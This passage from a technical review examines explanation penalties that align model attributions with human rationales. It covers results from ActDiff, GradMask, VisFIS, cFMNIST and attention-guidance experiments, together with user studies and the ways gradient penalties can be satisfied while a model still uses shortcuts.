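| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
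| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The overlap columns show results on the reversed data. On the heart task, the network with the highest AUC had a much lower overlap than ActDiff or GradMask. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its overlap fell. GradMask increased overlap but raised AUC only to 0.49, the level of random guessing. Across all individual networks, Viviano and colleagues found no clear relationship between overlap and AUC on either medical task. They now doubt that heatmaps can show whether a model has learned a shortcut.

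They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not be confined to one part of the image. X-ray machines at different hospitals can leave different traces across the whole image, including inside the mask, and a filter the network learns inside the mask can also respond to the background. This seems plausible, but the pneumonia overlaps were all so low that a relationship would be hard to detect.

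The results also provide little evidence about the input-gradient penalty. Viviano and colleagues searched for its weight between 0.0001 and 10 and selected 0.0001 on both reversed tasks, so the penalty probably had almost no effect. Ross and colleagues had typically used 1000, although the scales are not directly comparable.

The penalty is also unlikely to explain ActDiff's large gain on pneumonia. In a later search over a wider range, the selected penalty weight was about 10⁻¹², and AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the penalty is powerful even at tiny weights, but the gain more likely came from another difference in training, such as the learning rate, which was several hundred times lower than for the ordinary network.

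The results also depended on the validation data. Viviano and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point in their main experiments using X-rays in which the shortcut was already reversed. When they repeated the pneumonia task with the shortcut intact in the validation data, ActDiff's test AUC was 0.33, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training, even though its weight had barely changed (1 instead of 1.6). Some of the benefit remained on the heart task, where GradMask's AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues recommend always validating on data from a different source, but this is only possible when such data are available.

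### Controls that isolate the annotations

Training with random masks is the most direct control. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests on Decoy MNIST, the input-gradient penalty largely passed this control and contextual decomposition failed it. Erion and colleagues' gene-link penalty passed a similar test. The result from visual question answering therefore does not extend to every penalty. For a fair test, the random masks should cover as much of each image as the real ones, and researchers should tune the penalty weight separately for them. Otherwise, the real masks may perform better only because the weight suits them better.

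Random masks keep the form of the penalty but remove the information in the annotations. A plain regulariser, such as weight decay, a lower learning rate or Shrestha and colleagues' zero-score penalty, uses neither. If a plain regulariser does as well as the explanation penalty, there is no need to compute explanations during training.

Shrestha and colleagues also want researchers to report training accuracy, since a model that uses the right evidence should not need a drastic drop there to do well on the test. Such a drop is a useful warning sign, but some drop is unavoidable when a model stops using a good shortcut (10 points in the opening example). Researchers would learn more by reporting accuracy separately for the training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that has switched to the real feature should do much better on these than before, while one that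 has merely learned less should not improve beyond chance.

The penalty can reduce accuracy on unshifted test data, where there is no shortcut to remove. HINT with human cues lost 3.1 points on VQAv2, and ActDiff's AUC on the heart task fell from 0.93 to 0.63, so a hospital whose data had no shortcut would be better off without ActDiff.

Researchers can randomise the shortcut in the test data instead of reversing it. A model that follows the shortcut then scores no worse than one that guesses, so a regulariser cannot raise the score just by weakening what the model has learned. Decoy MNIST uses this design, so weaker training alone cannot explain the gains on it.

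## Plausibility, faithfulness and behaviour measured side by side

Accuracy on shifted test data measures how well a model performs without a shortcut, but not whether its explanations have become more plausible or faithful. Two studies measured all three on the same models. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trained models to answer questions about images. Dembinsky and colleagues later applied the same training objectives to pictures of clothes with planted shortcuts. The scores often moved in different directions, partly because each measures something narrower than its name suggests.

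### What the scores can show

Measures of plausibility compare an attribution with a human rationale. The simplest is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the human-drawn mask. Dembinsky and colleagues include negative attributions at their absolute value, whereas the share-outside loss ignores them. If the mask covers a fifth of the image, a uniform heatmap scores 0.2, so the score means little without the size of the object. When people have graded regions by importance instead of drawing a mask, researchers use rank agreement, usually Spearman's correlation between the human ranking of the regions and the model's. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Both scores are computed without changing the input, so they can't show what the model relies on.

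Researchers can test faithfulness with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which measure how far the model's confidence falls when part of the input is removed. Sufficiency is the fall when the model sees only the parts that its own attribution scores highest, and comprehensiveness is the fall when it sees everything except those parts. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness, but training on incomplete inputs can change both scores even if the explanations are no more accurate.

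The decaying degradation score (DDS) tests the whole ranking. A program deletes pixels in steps, once from the highest attribution to the lowest and once in the opposite order. After step i, $M_i$ is 1 if the model still predicts its original class under highest-first deletion and 0 if it does not. $L_i$ records the same for lowest-first deletion. The score is

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3$$

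With a good ranking, the prediction changes early when the top-ranked pixels are removed first and late when the bottom-ranked pixels are removed first. The cubed factor gives the early steps most of the weight. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 0.17, and the highest possible score is about 5.5.

With this weighting, an explanation can get a lower DDS because the evidence covers more pixels, even if the explanation is no worse. In an invented example, one network relies on a coloured square that covers 2% of the image, and its heatmap marks exactly that square. The first deletion step removes the square and changes the prediction, so the DDS is about 5.5. Another network relies on a whole garment. Its heatmap also ranks every pixel correctly, but the prediction stays the same for two deletion steps before it changes, so the DDS is only about 3.7. A high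 score also doesn't show that the evidence is appropriate, since the higher-scoring network here relies on a shortcut.

Reliance is easier to test when researchers build the images themselves. They can show the model only the object, or only the shortcut, and measure its accuracy on each. Dembinsky and colleagues call the difference "foreground preference":

$$\Phi = A_{\text{foreground only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

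This needs no attribution method, but Φ can rise when a model gets worse at using the shortcut without getting better at using the object. Both accuracies must therefore be reported with it. The images also look unlike ordinary ones, and a model may handle them better only because it saw similar images in training.

### The four VisFIS objectives

VisFIS, the method of Ying and colleagues, adds four objectives to the prediction loss. Their models receive an image as a set of boxes found by an object detector, and human annotations give each box an importance score. A threshold divides the boxes into important and unimportant ones. In the formulas, $x_e$ is the input with only the important boxes kept, and $x_u$ is the input with only the unimportant ones kept. A fixed vector replaces each box that is not kept. The human importance scores are $e$, and the model's attribution is $\tilde{e}$.

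Two of the objectives use the rationale to alter the input:

$$L_{\text{Suff}} = \text{CrossEntropy}\big(f_\theta(x_e),\, y\big), \qquad L_{\text{Unc}} = \text{KL}\big(\text{Uniform},\, f_\theta(x_u)\big)$$

The sufficiency objective, which shares its name with the faithfulness score, trains the model to give the correct answer from the important boxes alone. The uncertainty objective trains it to give every answer the same probability when the important boxes are missing. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If there are two possible answers, the divergence from equal probabilities is zero when the model gives them 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.51 when it gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

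The other two constrain the attribution:

$$L_{\text{Inv}} = \lVert \tilde e_u \rVert_1, \qquad L_{\text{Align}} = 1 - \cos(e, \tilde e)$$

Invariance scales the whole attribution to a fixed length, then penalises any attribution to unimportant boxes. Alignment compares the whole attribution with the human scores using cosine similarity. Ying and colleagues print the cosine as the loss, but minimising it would lower the similarity, so the formula here subtracts it from 1.

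For the review "Superb film, seen Tuesday", Sufficiency would train the model to answer "positive" from "superb" alone, and Uncertainty would train it to be uncertain when given only "film, seen Tuesday". Invariance would penalise attribution to "Tuesday", and Alignment would penalise any attribution that differs from a heatmap on "superb". Only Invariance and Alignment are explanation penalties in the strict sense, because Sufficiency and Uncertainty never compute an explanation. Those two are closer to Zaidan and colleagues' method of training on reviews with phrases deleted.

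### VisFIS on questions about images

The main experiments used CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions and exact masks of the objects that matter to each answer. To create shifted test data, Ying and colleagues grouped the questions by their opening words and divided each group 80 to 20 between the training and shifted test sets, so the kinds of question that were common in one were rare in the other.

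The table shows results for UpDn, a standard question-answering model. Values in the last three columns are multiplied by 100. Ying and colleagues computed them with an attribution method that shows the model one box at a time. They chose this method because it had the best faithfulness scores on this dataset.

| Training | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, shifted data | Rank agreement | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
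|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra objective | 71.4% | 36.8% | 28.8 | 34.7 | 47.6 |
| Random boxes hidden | 71.7% | 39.1% | 17.3 | −5.3 | 22.5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.9% | 40.9% | 16.3 | −6.7 | 26.5 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3% | 38.3% | 8.6 | 73.5 | 41.7 |
| Invariance | 71.4% | 38.9% | 28.6 | 35.8 | 48.2 |
| Alignment | 72.0% | 41.6% | 37.2 | 26.9 | 35.2 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 72.8% | 43.8% | 22.7 | −0.3 | 29.5 |

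VisFIS raised accuracy on shifted data from 36.8% to 43.8%, but reached only 33.3% with random annotations. Its gain therefore depended on the annotations, unlike the gains that Shrestha and colleagues reproduced with useless cues.

This control is easier to beat than it looks, because random annotations did worse than no extra objective. To find the cause, Ying and colleagues randomised the annotations for one objective at a time and kept the human ones for the other three. Accuracy on shifted data was 36.7% when Sufficiency had random annotations, which trained the model to answer from the wrong boxes. It was 39.6% for Alignment, 41.9% for Uncertainty and 44.2% for Invariance. Random annotations for Invariance did no harm, which suggests that human annotations contributed little through that objective. Human annotations clearly mattered for Alignment, so constraining an attribution can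 change behaviour in this setting.

A fairer control for Sufficiency hides a new random selection of boxes each time. This raised accuracy by 2.3 points, while hiding the boxes people considered unimportant raised it by 4.1, so more than half of Sufficiency's gain did not require annotations.

The overall gain also depended on how the data were divided. On three new random divisions of CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS improved shifted accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points, compared with 7 on the original division. The gains were 3.1 and 2.5 points on two sets of real photographs, and 1.1 points on CLEVR-XAI with LXMERT, a stronger pre-trained model. A gain of about 1 to 3 points therefore seems more typical than 7.

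The most accurate combination had less plausible explanations than the ordinary model (rank agreement of 22.7 versus 28.8). Alignment alone had the most plausible explanations and the second-highest accuracy on shifted data in the table. Across all the CLEVR-XAI models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19.

The faithfulness scores are harder to interpret. VisFIS greatly improved sufficiency but lowered comprehensiveness, and training with randomly hidden boxes did much the same. Both changes probably occurred because the models had been trained on incomplete images. Ying and colleagues conclude that training on human annotations generally did not make models easier to explain faithfully. The exception was Sufficiency combined with Uncertainty, which balanced the two scores better than the other methods.

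Uncertainty on its own shows how a model can meet an objective in an unintended way. When the model saw only unimportant boxes, its average confidence fell from 55% to 4%, as intended. But when it saw only the important boxes, it answered 10.8% of questions correctly, compared with 48.8% for the ordinary model. The incomplete images used in training had always lacked the important boxes, so the model probably learned to be unsure whenever anything was missing.

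### When plausibility goes with correct answers

Ying and colleagues then sorted about 4 million individual predictions into three groups by how faithful the explanation was, and fitted a curve in each group to show how the chance of a correct answer changed with plausibility. In the most faithful group, predictions were correct about 90% of the time when their explanations were most plausible and about 12.5% when they were least plausible. In the least faithful group, plausibility had essentially no relationship with correctness.

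This fits the view that a model is more likely to be right when it really uses the evidence people would use. An explanation that misrepresents the model's evidence can't show whether the model did this, however plausible it looks. Ying and colleagues therefore reject plausibility alone as a measure of correct reasoning. They acknowledge that the relationship may not be causal, since easy questions, for instance, might lead to both correct answers and explanations that are plausible and faithful.

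They also checked whether behavioural scores can replace shifted test data, which engineers often lack. The three scores were accuracy with only the important boxes, confidence with only the unimportant ones, and the stability of the answer when unimportant boxes are added or removed. Accuracy on ordinary test data correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding the three scores did not improve the prediction, which then correlated at 0.85.

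Ordinary accuracy should be a much worse guide when the training data contain a strong shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues built their dataset to contain one.

### Three shortcuts, two networks and six explanation methods

The cFMNIST dataset consists of small grey pictures of clothes pasted onto colour photographs, and the task is to recognise which of ten kinds of garment is shown. Each garment has a random size, angle and position, and its outline serves as the rationale. The dataset has 20,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and two test sets of 5,000 images each. A clean version has no shortcut, and three other versions each contain a different one.

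| Shortcut | What gives away the label | Real counterpart | Does hiding everything but the garment remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A coloured square in the top left corner | Markers in skin photographs | Yes |
| Background | The subject of the photograph behind the garment | Objects that usually appear in one setting | Yes |
| Colour | A tint over the whole image | Differences between hospitals' equipment | No |

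The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. One test set had the same correlation as the training images, and in the other the shortcut was random, so it matched the garment 10% of the time. As the correlation in training grew stronger, the ordinary network did better on the first test set and worse on the second, which confirms that it was using the shortcut.

Dembinsky and colleagues trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, from scratch and fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They tested each VisFIS objective separately and then all four together. They guided plain input gradients during training and checked the results with six explanation methods: saliency, SmoothGrad, occlusion, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. Saliency is the size of the input gradient, so it is the guided method itself. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 64 noisy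 copies of the image, and occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the change in the output.

The experiments covered five penalty weights between 0.05 and 1, with five training runs for each. The main text describes choosing the weight with the highest accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts, separately for each objective and dataset, but an appendix describes tuning it on the validation set. If the weight was chosen on the test set, the accuracy gains are somewhat too high, because each is the best of five results on the same images.

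### Better heatmaps with little change in accuracy

Invariance and Alignment, the objectives that constrain the attribution, raised the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. They raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average, even though the choice of weight may have favoured them. Training that altered the inputs raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the heatmaps less. Sufficiency gave the clearest accuracy gains.

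Heatmaps from Saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients improved most, while those from occlusion, LIME and SHAP showed smaller and less consistent improvements. Friedrich and colleagues found the same pattern on Decoy MNIST, where explanations looked much better under a penalised attribution method than under LIME. A score for whether garment pixels outrank background pixels also improved clearly, but a score for the overlap between heatmap and garment improved less. The objectives concentrated attribution on the garment more reliably than they made the heatmap match its shape.

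Sufficiency worked best for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, since showing only the garment removes these shortcuts. It helped less with colour, because the tint also covers the garment. Invariance and Alignment were more competitive there, but their gains were still small. Uncertainty rarely helped. No objective noticeably improved accuracy on the clean dataset, and many gains with random shortcuts came with lower accuracy on test data that kept the shortcut.

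Combining the objectives helped in some patch settings, but the separate benefits did not add up, and the combination often lost more accuracy on in-distribution data than the individual objectives did. On CLEVR-XAI, by contrast, all four together gave the highest accuracy. Dembinsky and colleagues reused the weights they had chosen for each objective separately, and acknowledge that tuning them jointly might have given better results.

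The tests with isolated evidence mostly agreed with the accuracy results. For patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, Sufficiency raised accuracy on garment-only images and made accuracy on shortcut-only images less dominant. But Sufficiency trains on garment-only images, so it was almost guaranteed to improve accuracy on them. Accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts is better evidence that the network's behaviour changed.

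Invariance had only a small effect, whereas Ross and colleagues' penalty removed nearly all the harm from a similar square in Decoy MNIST. The averages here include harder shortcuts and settings with little to correct, but the penalties also differ. Ross and colleagues push the gradient outside the object towards zero. Invariance, as Dembinsky and colleagues define it, penalises only the share of attribution that falls outside the object. A network can reduce that share by responding more strongly to the garment while still responding to the square as before.

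The weights may also have been too small. Ross and colleagues recommend weighting the penalty so that it roughly equals the prediction loss. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, no weight exceeded 1, even though the Invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the prediction loss, especially for the transformer. They reply that even small weights changed the explanations and that larger ones then added little. The heatmaps had therefore stopped changing, but a stronger penalty might still have changed the network's behaviour.

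### When behaviour improves and faithfulness falls

Neither kind of objective reliably made explanations more faithful. For ResNet18, Invariance and Alignment raised the DDS of gradient-based explanations in only some settings. The transformer's scores rose more often, mostly where they had been low, but no objective was consistently best. Deleting pixels by adding noise instead of replacing them with the average colour led to similar conclusions.

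In two cases the scores clearly diverged. When backgrounds matched the garment in 95% of training images, Sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate when tested on random backgrounds and increased its foreground preference. However, the DDS fell for all six explanation methods.

In the other case, the patch matched the garment 95% of the time, and the combined objective improved almost every measure. The network was more accurate with random patches, did better on the garment alone and worse on the patch alone, and its heatmaps concentrated much more on the garment. But the DDS fell across the explanation methods.

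Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the explanations towards the garment more than it shifted the network's behaviour. The network still responded to the patch to some extent, and the new heatmaps understated this. The ordinary network's heatmaps could be highly faithful because they marked the patch it was using. If so, training would have improved the network but given users a less accurate account of how much it still responded to the patch.

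The score itself may explain part of the drop. As in the invented example with the square and the garment, a network that relies on one small patch changes its prediction at the first deletion step, while a network that relies on a garment can keep its prediction for several. The DDS would then fall even if the new heatmap were perfectly accurate. The published scores can't separate this effect from a real loss of faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues themselves ask whether deletion-based scores capture the right notion of faithfulness for models trained this way.

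They also note that artificial shortcuts are simpler than real ones, and that they tested only one guided method and a fixed set of explanation methods. Choosing the penalty weight for plausibility, faithfulness or reliance, instead of accuracy, can also change which objective looks best, and a gain on one measure does not reliably bring gains on the others. They don't reject explanation penalties in general, and cite the work on crack tips as a case where constraining the attribution was useful because the target was based on physics.

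The two studies differ on how much constraining an attribution can change behaviour. Alignment gave one of the larger gains on CLEVR-XAI but only a small one on cFMNIST. This may be partly because in CLEVR-XAI the model chooses among a few boxes that each hold an object, while in cFMNIST the attribution covers thousands of pixels. Both studies found that plausibility was a poor guide to accuracy, and that altering the inputs could improve behaviour without making explanations more plausible.

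### Whether people understand these models better

Very few studies have tested whether training on rationales helps people understand a model; most asked people which explanation they preferred. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a similar gap in wider research on whether correct explanations help users, which has mostly focused on trust. An explanation may increase a person's trust in a model even if they don't understand how it works.

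People seem to prefer explanations from models trained on human rationales. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained two similar networks on film reviews, one with rationales and one without. Crowd workers compared the three sentences each network weighted most heavily and judged which set better supported the label. They preferred the rationale-trained network's sentences for 43.5% of reviews and the other network's for 20.5%, and judged the two sets equal for the rest.

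The comparison covered only the 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly. When Strout and colleagues looked at reviews that both had misclassified, the rationale-trained network tended to highlight sentences supporting the wrong label, while the other network highlighted more sentences supporting the correct label. The sample was too small for a firm conclusion. If the pattern holds, the preferred explanations would make a mistake more convincing, though they might also better explain why the network made it.

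*Taking a HINT* (2019), the paper that introduced the HINT penalty, reports a similar preference for models that caption photographs. Of 1,000 responses from 42 workers, 49.9% favoured the penalised model's heatmaps and 33.1% favoured the ordinary model's. The researchers had both models explain the same correct caption so that accuracy would not affect the comparison. The workers rated how reasonable the models looked, so the result measures plausibility.

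A small study suggests that explanations can easily affect people's trust in a model. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), 17 students watched a model learn over several rounds. Without explanations, 35% believed that it had learned the correct rule. Only 12% believed this when they saw explanations that never settled on that rule. Their lower trust is reasonable if the explanations are faithful, but a penalty that improved the explanations without improving the model could raise trust without good reason.

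The most direct test of understanding is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and guesses the model's output. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) ran such a test with five annotators and 50 short film reviews. All four models in the table had been trained on human rationales. The annotators saw the words each method highlighted, guessed whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative", and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

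| Source of the highlighted words | Guesses that matched the model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| UNIREX, separate explainer network | 83.6% | 2.77 |
| SGT+P, attributions | 80.8% | 2.34 |
| UNIREX, attributions | 72.0% | 2.00 |
| A2R+P, selects words and then predicts from them | 41.2% | 2.83 |

The A2R+P highlights were very similar to human rationales, but annotators did worse than chance at guessing the model's predictions from them. The model often predicted the wrong label while highlighting words that a person would choose for the correct label. Annotators were also more confident with these highlights than with those of the other three models. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this danger of a plausible explanation misleading people about what the model does.

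The study doesn't show that the other highlights helped. Without highlights, annotators identified the correct sentiment 92% of the time. The best UNIREX model was about 94% accurate on this dataset, so someone who ignored the highlights and judged only the review would match the model's prediction roughly 87% of the time, if their errors and the model's were unrelated. That is slightly more than the 83.6% annotators achieved with highlights. Chan and colleagues also did not test explanations from an ordinary model, and agreement between the annotators was low.

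The largest study, *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022), tested whether more plausible heatmaps help people distinguish photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. Some of the 1,560 participants saw output from ordinary detectors, and others from detectors trained to focus on regions that people had marked as important. The guided detectors' heatmaps were much closer to the participants' own markings, with a mean squared error of 0.13 compared with 0.24.

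The closer match did not help participants. They were about 56% accurate whether they saw no output from a detector, only a heatmap, or a heatmap with the detector's decision. Their accuracy rose to 59% when they saw only the decision, and to 61% when it came from a guided detector. The guided detectors were about 60% accurate, compared with 50% for the ordinary ones, which could explain the extra gain. People generally agreed with a detector more often when they saw a heatmap along with its decision, although they were less accurate than with the decision alone. Boyd and colleagues suggest that the heatmap made people too confident in the detector.

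Better evidence of understanding comes from methods that don't train on rationales. In Plumb and colleagues' study of house prices, people could control a network more easily after training had made it simpler to explain. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that shows people a model's rules as a decision tree and lets them rewrite the rules. Among 43 participants, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them. Part of the benefit may come from writing the rules, since people tend to learn more from producing material than from reading it.

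None of these studies asked people to find a shortcut that a model still used after training with an explanation penalty. Such a test could compare how well people find the shortcut using heatmaps from the penalised model and from an ordinary one. It would show whether the penalty helps users notice the remaining faults or hides them.

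## How a model can satisfy the penalty while relying on the same features

An explanation penalty measures one type of attribution, and only at the training examples. Two models with the same attributions at those examples get the same penalty, even if only one of them depends on a shortcut.

### Different gradients, identical predictions

When a softmax turns raw class scores into probabilities, only the differences between the scores matter, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this also holds when the added amount depends on the input. If $f_i(x)$ is the score for class i and g is any function of the input, then

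$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

because $e^{g(x)}$ cancels. The gradient of every score, however, changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

Suppose a film review classifier has two input features. Feature s measures how much the review praises the film, and t is 1 if the review mentions Tuesday and −1 if it doesn't. The model uses only t. The table shows the effect of adding 2s − 2t to both scores.

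| | Original model | With 2s − 2t added |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "positive" | 2t | 2s |
| Score for "negative" | −2t | 2s − 4t |
| Probability of "positive" at t = 1 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Gradient of the "positive" score with respect to s | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient of the "positive" score with respect to t | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient of the log-probability of "positive" with respect to t, at t = 1 | 0.072 | 0.072 |

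Both models label every review by whether it mentions Tuesday. But in the altered model, the gradient of the "positive" score is nonzero only for the praise feature. A squared penalty on that score's gradient with respect to t, the Tuesday feature, therefore falls from 4 to 0, while the prediction loss stays the same.

This problem does not affect gradients of log-probabilities, because the probabilities have not changed. Ross and colleagues' penalty, which uses the summed log-probabilities, is 14.9 for both models at t = 1. The problem also does not affect GradMask, which uses the difference between two class scores, because g cancels in the difference. It can affect a penalty on Grad-CAM if the calculation starts from the gradient of a single class score, as it usually does.

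Log-probabilities are only a partial defence. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small, rapid ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient can change by as much as 10. Their argument proves that such models exist, but not that ordinary training finds them.

Score gradients usually look sensible, even though they can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the gradients reflect what a network has implicitly learned about typical images of a class, more than how it tells classes apart. In one test, they used the gradients of several networks to choose unimportant pixels, replaced those pixels, and measured the accuracy of an ordinary network. Gradients from a network trained with a penalty on gradient size, and from one trained to model the images, identified unimportant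 pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. A heatmap can therefore look reasonable, and even identify unimportant pixels, without describing the particular network it came from.

### Zero slope at every training example

Using log-probabilities does nothing about a second gap, which comes from measuring slopes only at the training examples. Suppose x records whether a photograph has a caption, so it is always 0 or 1 in the training data. The model's output depends on nothing but the caption, through the function

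$$h(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3, \qquad h'(x) = 6x(1-x)$$

| x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output h(x) | 0 | 0.028 | 0.5 | 0.972 | 1 |
| Slope h′(x) | 0 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0 |

The slope of h is zero at both values of x that occur in training, so an input-gradient penalty is zero for every example. Yet removing the caption changes the output from 1 to 0. The penalty is still zero if h is turned into a probability, because the gradient of any smooth function of h is a multiple of h′. Adding more photographs doesn't change this if x is 0 or 1 in all of them.

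This is the saturation problem that motivates path methods. Integrated gradients with a reference of 0 would give the caption its correct attribution of 1. Saturation is a side effect of training in an ordinary network, but with a gradient penalty it becomes one of the ways to lower the loss.

### Guiding attention in a sentiment classifier

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether a real language model closes this kind of gap or exploits it. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa to label 6,920 short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative, and derived the rationales with a heuristic. They ran each setting 15 times with different random seeds. The penalty was the mean absolute difference between the attribution and the rationale, each scaled to add up to 1.

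The main guided methods were top-layer attention, which is local, and attention rollout, which is global. Two of the non-guided methods, ALTI and DecompX, break each word's vector into contributions from the input words and track them through the network. ALTI covers only the attention part of each layer, while DecompX covers the whole layer and can include the final classification head. On the unpenalised model, these methods did best on tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

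Ferreira and colleagues balanced the penalty against the prediction loss in two ways. In joint training, they tried penalty weights of 0.6, 1 and 1.4 and kept the one with the lowest prediction loss. In constrained training, they first trained on the penalty alone to find how low it could go, then minimised the prediction loss while holding the penalty close to that minimum.

The table shows plausibility on held-out extracts, measured as the percentage chance that a randomly chosen rationale word scores higher than a randomly chosen word outside the rationale. A random ranking would score 50.

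| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |

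Joint training on attention more than doubled the plausibility of attention, from 35.6 to 78.6, but the plausibility of DecompX with the classification head barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. Forcing the penalty lower raised the plausibility of attention further but slightly lowered that of DecompX. Even when Ferreira and colleagues trained a model on the attention penalty without any prediction loss, DecompX scored only 53.0.

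ALTI is the exception, rising from 59.0 to 64.5 and then to 68.3. It uses the attention weights of every layer, including the guided one, so some of this rise may only reflect the change in top-layer attention.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the penalty mostly made attention a less faithful explanation, rather than making the model rely more on the rationale words. As evidence, they compared each attribution method's word rankings in a penalised model with its rankings in an unpenalised one. Guiding attention changed the attention rankings but left those of the other methods mostly unchanged.

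All of this evidence comes from attributions, which do not measure reliance directly. The extracts have no known shortcut, and Ferreira and colleagues did not delete words from the penalised models' inputs to see which ones mattered. Their conclusion is still likely, because several attribution methods that work differently agree.

### Local and global guidance

A model can easily satisfy a penalty on top-layer attention because the layers below have already mixed information from different words. Suppose the top layer puts all its attention on the position of "superb", but in the layer below, the vector at that position took 80% of its content from "Tuesday" and 20% from "superb". Top-layer attention gives "superb" a score of 1. Rollout multiplies the weights of the two layers and gives "Tuesday" 0.8 and "superb" 0.2. (The full method also allows for the part of each vector that bypasses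 attention.) The model would fully satisfy a penalty on top-layer attention but not one on rollout.

A penalty on rollout also acts directly on the attention weights of every layer. In the constrained models, it changed the results of every method, including DecompX without the classification head, whose score rose from 57.5 to 81.3. When Ferreira and colleagues guided input × gradient, another global method, constrained training again changed the results of all the other methods they checked.

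Choosing a global method was not enough on its own, however. With joint training, rollout's plausibility rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. The model had barely reduced the penalty, which stood at 0.064 when 0.032 was achievable, so this was not a case of satisfying the penalty while relying on the same features. With attention, the penalty was 0.040 when 0.030 was achievable. Larger penalty weights, up to 100, eventually brought both penalties to their minimum, but prediction loss rose more with rollout than with attention.

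This suggests why local guidance seems to reduce accuracy so little. The attention penalty can fall a long way without much effect on predictions because reducing it requires little change in the rest of the network. Choosing λ by prediction loss makes the problem worse because it favours settings in which the explanation improves easily or hardly at all. If the heatmap improves and accuracy doesn't fall, the guidance may have succeeded, or the penalty may have left most of the model unaffected.

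### Plausible words and accuracy on unfamiliar reviews

The model most clearly came to rely on the rationale words in the constrained rollout setting. If that reliance were the reason for better performance on unfamiliar text, this model should have done best there. The table gives F1 scores on the original kind of data and on four other collections of reviews.

| Training | Original data | Movies (long reviews) | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
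|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.4 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 83.9 |
| Attention, constrained | 94.5 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 94.5 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, constrained | 91.1 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 92.4 | 81.4 |

It did worst on all five. Joint training on attention, which hardly changed DecompX, did slightly better than no penalty on average, scoring 95.1 on Yelp and 91.9 on IMDB. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of this gain to a few unpenalised runs that did badly. The F1 of unpenalised models on the long film reviews had a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs. An average over three runs, as in Joshi and colleagues' experiments with BigBird, can therefore vary a lot by chance. The penalty may help mainly by making bad runs rarer.

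Ferreira and colleagues also found that, across individual runs, neither accuracy nor plausibility on the original data predicted accuracy on unfamiliar reviews. Plausibility measured on the unfamiliar reviews did not predict it either. They measured this on the long film reviews and 50 Yelp reviews, which they annotated with the help of a language model and then corrected by hand.

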